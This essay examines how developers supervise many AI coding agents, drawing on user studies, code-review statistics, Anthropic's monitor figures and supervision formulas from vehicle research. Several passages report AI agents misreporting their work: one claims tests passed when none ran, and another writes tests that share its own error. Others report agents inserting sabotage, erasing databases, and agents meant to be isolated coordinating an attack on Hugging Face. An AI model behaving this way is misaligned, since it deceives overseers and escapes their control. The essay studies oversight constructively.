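The developer's fourth agent should have finished by now, but it has spent 15 minutes rerunning the same failing test. Its window looks as busy as it would if the agent were making progress. The developer stops the agent and restarts it with clearer instructions.

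The first agent reports that the frozen-camera alert is ready and passes its tests. The agent wrote the alert to go off when pictures stop arriving, and wrote a test that confirms it does. Drone 4's camera kept sending pictures while frozen, so a developer who looks only at the test results will merge an alert that would have missed that failure.

Another problem at the merge is that the first and second agents have both rewritten the same part of the map screen. They worked in separate copies, so neither overwrote the other's changes, but the developer now has to reconcile the two versions.

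### How developers keep track of their agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several agents, half of them research interns. On average, the participants did 45% of their coding with several agents at once, 49% with one agent and 6% without AI. They most commonly ran three agents at a time, and each person's maximum was usually between three and eight. One person described handing small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

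People mostly started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. They then spent the waiting time supervising. One developer who ran five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

Long and colleagues identified five practices that made this manageable. The first is planning. Developers split a large goal into small tasks, chose one to follow closely, and gave each agent the relevant files, constraints and criteria for success. The second is isolating. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not touch the same code, which would have prevented the clash over the map screen. One developer found that untangling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

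Logging means writing down what each agent was told and what it decided. Seven people kept text files for this. Another person turned to a second agent and then couldn't remember or find the instructions given to the first. To observe the agents, ten people arranged their screens so they could see every agent at a glance, though the windows became too small to show much detail.

The last practice, triaging, means deciding which agent to help next. Developers usually stepped in when an agent had finished, had a question, had hit an error or was taking unusually long. They often missed the questions and errors, and found an agent stuck only when they happened to look. In the flood example, a completion signal would prompt the developer to review the frozen-camera alert promptly, but would not reveal that the alert checks for the wrong fault.

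### More tickets but no clear gain in control

Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, around these practices. It points out tasks that depend on each other or change the same file, suggests which to run together, and saves a summary of each agent's work. A dashboard shows a card for every task, and the card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer.

Sixteen developers from the same company tried the tool. All but one rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each had 20 minutes to work on each of two small apps, once with the tool and once without, and the order varied. Each app came with six tickets (written descriptions of jobs to do).

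| Average per participant | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

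Participants worked 63% faster with the tool than without it, and at their busiest they ran about one more agent at once. The comparison may understate the benefit, because six of the eight people who had the tool first said they applied what they had learned from it in their later session without it, and because anyone who finished all six tickets early had nothing more to do.

But the participants did not have to review code, handle pull requests or merge anything. The researchers checked only that each completed ticket matched a change in the code. A ticket took about 3.7 minutes without the tool and 2.2 minutes with it. If the developer also spent five minutes reviewing each ticket, the totals would be 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the 63% gain would shrink to 20%.

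The last two rows of the table show no statistically significant change. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in control. Still, the rating for noticing when an agent needed help rose by more than two and a half points and the rating for control by less than half a point, so the tool helped much more with noticing than with control. A developer who knows that an agent is waiting may still not know whether its approach is right. Nine of the 16 found the agents' output no easier or harder to verify with the tool, four found it easier, and three found it harder.

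Some participants also felt that they knew the code less well with the tool. Its summaries spared them the tedious work of figuring out what an agent had been doing each time they returned to it, but that work had also refreshed their memory. One described this as "giving up my internal representation", and another admitted to "not thinking as hard". A third compared it to an engineer becoming a manager, who focuses more on the goals but knows less about the details needed to step in. Helicopter pilots who received a single suggested plan seemed to lose track of their drones in a similar way.

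These are impressions from interviews, and Long and colleagues did not test what anyone knew about the code. Twenty minutes with an unfamiliar app is also too short to show what happens to someone's knowledge of a program they have maintained for years. A better test would have developers fix a bug by hand after working for several weeks with or without such summaries.

### What developers check, and what they take on trust

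Developers had described trouble with unfamiliar code a year earlier. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most participants worked for well-funded companies, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people with tighter budgets or longer-running agents may work differently.

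Developers did much of their supervising before an agent started. They wrote standing instructions about the project and listed things the agent must never delete. They then drafted a plan with the agent, split the work into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important lines themselves. One had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone because it could make a technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later.

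Judging how much detail to give an agent was the hard part. A developer may need to tell it things that any colleague would take for granted, such as which programming language to use. But if the instructions take longer to write than the code, using the agent saves no time.

Once an agent was running, the developers rarely watched it. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a task taking too long. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start over. This may help explain why a better dashboard did little to improve people's success at redirecting agents.

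Most of the discussion was about checking the finished work, which is slow because developers have to understand a lot of code they didn't write. One person spent a long time finding out how to change a font size. After asking an agent to fix a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts.

Some were very thorough. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. But Dhanorkar and colleagues also found four rules of thumb that developers used to save time:

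- If the plan is good, the agent has probably followed it.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look at the code or the agent's summary will reveal any serious problem.
- With an unfamiliar language or library, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

All four could let the faulty camera alert through. The plan included an alert for frozen cameras, the test passed, and a summary would describe the alert as working. A developer who didn't know the camera software would have no reason to doubt it. The test is especially misleading because the same agent wrote it and the alert, with the same misunderstanding in both.

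Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is fair, since nobody can read everything that several agents produce. The rules suit a demonstration prototype better than software for rescue drones, where the same mistakes would be dangerous. One developer thought that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. Tests would have caught the faulty alert, provided the person writing them remembered that a frozen camera can keep sending pictures.

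Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. This helps if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but both could misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

### Approving each step or letting the agent run

Coding tools can also make an agent wait for permission while it works. Anthropic originally set its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. This is level 5 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

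Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic has since made auto mode, which lets Claude work for longer without interruption, the default on several of its subscription plans. It says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Even if that is true, manual review is a weak baseline when users approve almost every request.

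Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. How often they approve something harmful would be a more useful measure. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents, and 94% failed to notice that the agent had inserted sabotage. Even with an explicit warning on the screen, 56% accepted malicious code.

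Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. According to Blockchain News, the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work in response to a message) compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the same pattern.

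The two trends are compatible because someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt it, much as a supervisor with a veto does. More interruptions therefore don't show that experienced users are more watchful. People who keep using the tool for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. Anthropic points out, in a passage that The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, that some users may simply have been changing the default settings to suit their preferences.

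The median turn lasted 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. A developer can easily wait for one agent to finish a typical turn, but has time to start several more agents during the longest ones.

### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of AI coding on a whole software company, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By the end of the study, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as the work of AI.

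In April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests each, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. AI accounted for only part of this increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, to remove changes that affected everyone, and estimated that AI tools had raised output by a factor of about 1.5. They measured the use of AI tools but not how many agents each person ran at once, so the study can't show how output changes with a third or fourth agent.

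The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. People still approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

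Other projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human review was rarest for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents. The share of their pull requests that humans reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so part of the overall drop came from changes in which projects the data included.

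When people do review AI-written code, it may take them more effort. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

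### What a steady revert rate can hide

Less human review did not lead to an obvious rise in bad code at the company. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or declined a little. He and colleagues rightly see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts should have become more common if the agents had regularly broken the product in ways that people noticed and could fix only by removing the change.

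The merge rate is a worse measure of how well people review than the revert rate, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate. The revert rate is still a poor measure, because a change is reverted only if a defect gets past the reviewers, someone notices it, and someone decides to undo the change rather than patch it.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious defect. Careful reviewers catch 60 and miss 40. Developers later notice 20 of the missed defects. They patch ten and revert the changes containing the other ten, so the revert rate is 1%.

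Now suppose the reviewers are in a hurry and catch only 20 defects, so 80 get through. Fewer people know the code, so they notice only a quarter of these, again 20, and again revert ten changes. The revert rate is still 1%, but 60 defects now go unnoticed instead of 20.

The steady rate could equally mean that the automated reviewers are as good as the people they replaced, or that the agents make fewer mistakes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and would not show whether the code had become harder to maintain. They also note that the company's AI label may apply more often to safer changes.

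The researchers also found that, at developers' April 2026 level of AI use, the number of pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold, while pull requests as a whole grew 1.8-fold. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs that nobody had found time for or new ones that agents had introduced. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, but this comparison leaves out fixes by their colleagues.

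A company could test its code review by planting known, harmless defects in a sample of pull requests and counting how many the human and automated reviewers catch. It could also have experts examine a random sample of merged changes some months later, including those a reviewer approved without comment. Either method would measure the quality of review more directly than waiting for someone to notice a problem.

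### Thirty thousand agents at one company

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the figure at "over 30,000". Anthropic reported these numbers itself. Neither article mentions how many people supervise the agents, so the fan-out, or number of agents per supervisor, can't be calculated.

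People could not approve the actions of so many agents one by one. Anthropic says a software monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. The company analysed more than a billion decisions by agents in August, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated checks. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

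These safety checks are separate from ordinary code review. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. People can properly study fifty cases a week, but they see only the cases the software selects. One block in 47,000 decisions could mean either that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful or that the monitor often fails to detect it.

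## Which lessons from vehicles carry over to AI agents

Like the supervisor over the flooded valley, a developer with four coding agents has several units working at once and can give only one of them full attention. Designs that help with vehicles should therefore help with agents too. But each design relies on some feature of vehicles, such as a drone's ability to hover or the fact that anyone can see a crash, and a software agent needs an equivalent.

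### Giving an agent a task instead of steps

Task-based guidance carries over most easily, since people already use coding agents this way. But it works only if the developer's instructions are enough to define the task. In the Munich helicopter simulator, the commander picks "Recon" from a menu, and engineers have already defined what it takes to observe a landing zone. A developer instead describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent has to work out whatever the description omits.

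One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent given that description may add T as another point on the route, when the program needs a setting for how long the break lasts.

An agent's plan is also less useful than a drone's for spotting trouble. A drone that leaves its planned route probably has a problem. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' stated plans with their recorded actions in 2,646 coding sessions. On average, the agents skipped 28% of the steps they had planned. But developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan. The comparison was coarse, because it sorted all actions into six types, such as reading or editing files. Still, the result suggests that an alarm for every departure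 from the plan would mostly waste the developer's time.

### Waiting without doing harm

Unlike a vehicle, a coding agent doesn't drain a battery or block traffic while it waits for an answer. If it works in its own copy of the code, the developer can leave it waiting overnight, though colleagues may change the main version in the meantime.

This state is safe only if stopping midway does no harm. Suppose the agent working on the flight records also has to move old records to a new database, and it deletes each original after copying it. If it stops halfway to ask about gaps in the position data, neither database is complete. A safer procedure is to copy everything, ask the question, and delete the old records only after the developer has checked the copy.

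The developer also needs a way to undo what the agent has done. A developer can restore an earlier version of the code in seconds, while nobody can undo a vehicle collision. But restoring the code does not recall an email or reverse a payment. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the company Replit that erased databases. One of their participants experimented with agents only in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can't affect anything important. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when an agent's actions are irreversible. An agent's safe state therefore depends largely on the limits the developer places on its access before it starts.

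### Interrupting only for exceptions

A robotaxi drives by itself and sends a request when it is unsure. Similarly, an agent can work without interruption and request approval only before certain actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person who arrives after a consequential change has no real control, but that a step that only reads information may need no approval.

Such an agent might interrupt very rarely. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's full set of 5,851 sessions, 1,148 of the 355,942 actions matched a list of commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is one action in 310, or about one for every five sessions. A developer could give each of these proper attention, which is hard when an agent requests approval for every command. But a list like this also includes harmless deletions of temporary files, and it would miss an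 email sent to the wrong customer.

A rule about dangerous actions also doesn't catch work that is harmless to carry out but wrong. The agent that built the faulty camera alert edited a file, ran a test and reported that it had finished, and none of those steps would have triggered a request.

### Fan-out for software agents

Suppose an agent works alone for 40 minutes, and the developer then needs 10 minutes to review the result and assign the next task. The formula from the laboratory studies gives:

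fan-out = 40 / 10 + 1 = 5 agents

The table shows how the answer changes with the length of the work and the review. The last column is the amount of work the developer can check in an hour, measured in tasks of the original size.

| Case | Agent works alone | Review | Fan-out | Tasks checked per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 | 6 |
| Task twice as large, review twice as long | 80 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 | 6 |
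| Task twice as large, same review | 80 minutes | 10 minutes | 9 | 12 |
| Original task, agent twice as fast | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 | 6 |
| Original task, more careful review | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 | 3 |

Letting agents work alone for longer helps only if the time the developer spends checking grows more slowly than the time the agents spend working. If both double, the developer can still run only five agents and gets no more done.

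A faster agent lowers the fan-out because it finishes sooner and needs the developer again. The developer still checks six tasks an hour, but now needs only three agents to stay busy. A longer neglect time is almost always better for a drone that watches a valley all day, but an agent has a task to finish, so the amount of work a developer can properly check in an hour is a better measure than the number of agents.

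A developer can easily keep the review at 10 minutes, however long the agent works, by reading only its summary. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents typically took 59 actions and made four claims in their final report. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. According to the formula, a developer who reviewed this way could supervise nine agents, but would be checking a smaller share of the work.

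### Spare capacity for surges

A developer with five of these agents spends every minute on reviews. Cummings and Mitchell cite being busy 70% of the time as the point where performance suffers. Staying below that limit allows up to 35 minutes of reviews in each 50-minute cycle, enough for three agents.

Agents can also need help all at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. If a shared test server breaks down, every agent that depends on it stops. For most programming, the resulting queue of requests for help only delays the work, and the developer can shorten the next one by starting fewer agents. Agents that answer customers or defend a network can't wait as safely, so they need people in reserve.

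The harder problem is that an overloaded reviewer may not leave a visible queue. In San Francisco, cars stopped in the road showed that Waymo's assistants couldn't keep up. But a developer who falls behind can clear the backlog by approving work faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation." It can continue for a long time before anything obviously fails.

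Idle agents add to the pressure. One developer told Long and colleagues that replying late to an agent was "wasting my agent's time". A team that wants spare capacity therefore has to limit the number of agents or reviews in advance, because agents, unlike vehicles, don't cause traffic jams that would force it to slow down.

### A separate team for serious incidents

Waymo's Event Response Team deals with collisions so that other assistants can keep answering routine requests. A company with many agents could have a similar team for cases where an agent erases data or enters a system it has no permission to use. Without one, a developer dealing with the damage would have to neglect every other agent. The team would need the authority to stop all the agents at once and access to records that the agents can't alter.

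Reconstructing an incident involving AI agents is likely to take longer than reconstructing a car crash, which happens in one place and often in view of cameras. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by the AI evaluator METR, explains that the researchers had over a thousand very long records to analyse and left much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents and, The Decoder reports, acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months. An incident team therefore needs some people who can act within minutes and others who have time to investigate.

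### Work that looks finished

The researchers in the maze study could see when a robot had stopped or needed help. But an AI agent that misunderstands its task in the fifth minute may keep working without visible trouble for another 35 minutes and deliver something that looks complete. Its neglect time was five minutes, but the developer will record 40 unless the review reveals the mistake.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how often people catch such mistakes. They gave 36 people who knew basic Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the visible checks but had a hidden fault. They warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

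In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they did only something general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five, they produced a result that exposed the fault but didn't recognise what it meant.

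Tasks in which participants recognised the fault took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairs, but if careful reviews take twice as long, the fan-out in the table drops from five to three. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not differ reliably between faults that people fixed and those they didn't. Similar sensors were used to estimate the workload of swarm commanders and delivery drone pilots, but they may be of little use for telling whether a person is checking the right thing.

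A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people. If the effect is real, an agent that usually succeeds will be harder to supervise than one would expect from its error rate.

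The overall success rate is specific to these tasks. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the refund task and 8% in the hardest one. One participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. People might check rescue software more carefully, but they would also have far more code to read.

AI agents' reports can make failures harder to find. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported that all tests had passed, although the log showed it had only searched the test files, not run them.

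### Agents that make the same mistake

Vehicles of one type can fail together, as the blackout showed. AI agents can too, because a developer's agents often run on copies of one model. This also makes it less reliable to have one agent check another, since a second agent that reviews the camera alert may misinterpret it the same way the first did.

Using models from different companies only partly protects against shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. As models improve,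 their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

A majority vote doesn't solve this. In a test of 15 models described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

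Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. All these figures come from questions with short answers. A program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so agents' coding mistakes may overlap less.

### Numbers, speed and messages

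A developer can start 50 more AI agents with a few commands, whereas an air force has to buy each additional drone. No physical limit therefore keeps the number of agents near the fan-out, which is the number one person can supervise effectively.

Agents can also work faster than anyone can follow. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, while an adult reads about five. Drone pilots can glance at a map to see where everything is, but a supervisor can't learn anything about an agent's work from its position on a screen.

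The fan-out formula treats units as independent, but agents may not be independent if they can exchange messages. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A supervisor who inspects agents one at a time could miss a plan that involves many of them.

### Letting other AI systems sort and summarise

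If agents write more than people can read, something has to select what people see. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervising many agents as a problem of dividing scarce human attention, and suggests that automated supervisors may help. An AI system could read every line, compare it with the developer's instructions and pick out the few decisions that need a person.

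Some evidence suggests that help of this kind saves time. The tool that Long and colleagues built let developers complete more tickets and notice sooner when an agent needed them, but it did not clearly increase their control. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

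Other researchers are working on how to choose what to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces tests for systems that direct people to an agent's most consequential decisions, including requirements that the agent left out. A system that did this well might have caught the faulty camera alert.

The main objection is that the AI checker may share the agents' blind spots. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found this problem in their own method, which used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims in the agents' reports. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they accepted 36% of the claims, while the model had accepted 67%. The model was too generous to the agent in 37 cases and too strict in seven.

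The figures cover only claims that simple text matching couldn't settle, so they don't show how often agents' reports are false. The checker came from the same model family as most of the agents, which is consistent with the objection. But the researchers didn't try a checker from another family, which might have been just as lenient.

Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was particularly strong for models from the same company as the grader. Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which Kim and colleagues cite, also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

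An AI checker with blind spots can still be useful if people keep doing the checks they did before. The risk comes when they read only what it selects. Suppose a month of agents' work contains 100 faults, and a developer who skims everything catches 40. The checker then selects a fifth of the changes, few enough for the developer to read closely and catch three-quarters of the faults in them. If that fifth contains 80 faults, the developer catches 60. If it contains only 40 because the checker shares the agents' blind spots, the developer catches 30, which is fewer than by skimming.

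Some checks avoid this problem because they require no judgement. Ordinary software can search the log and flag any claim that tests passed when no test run was recorded. For checks that do require judgement, the developer can regularly read a random sample of the changes that the AI system did not select. Without that sample, the two cases are hard to tell apart, because the developer finds plenty of faults in both.
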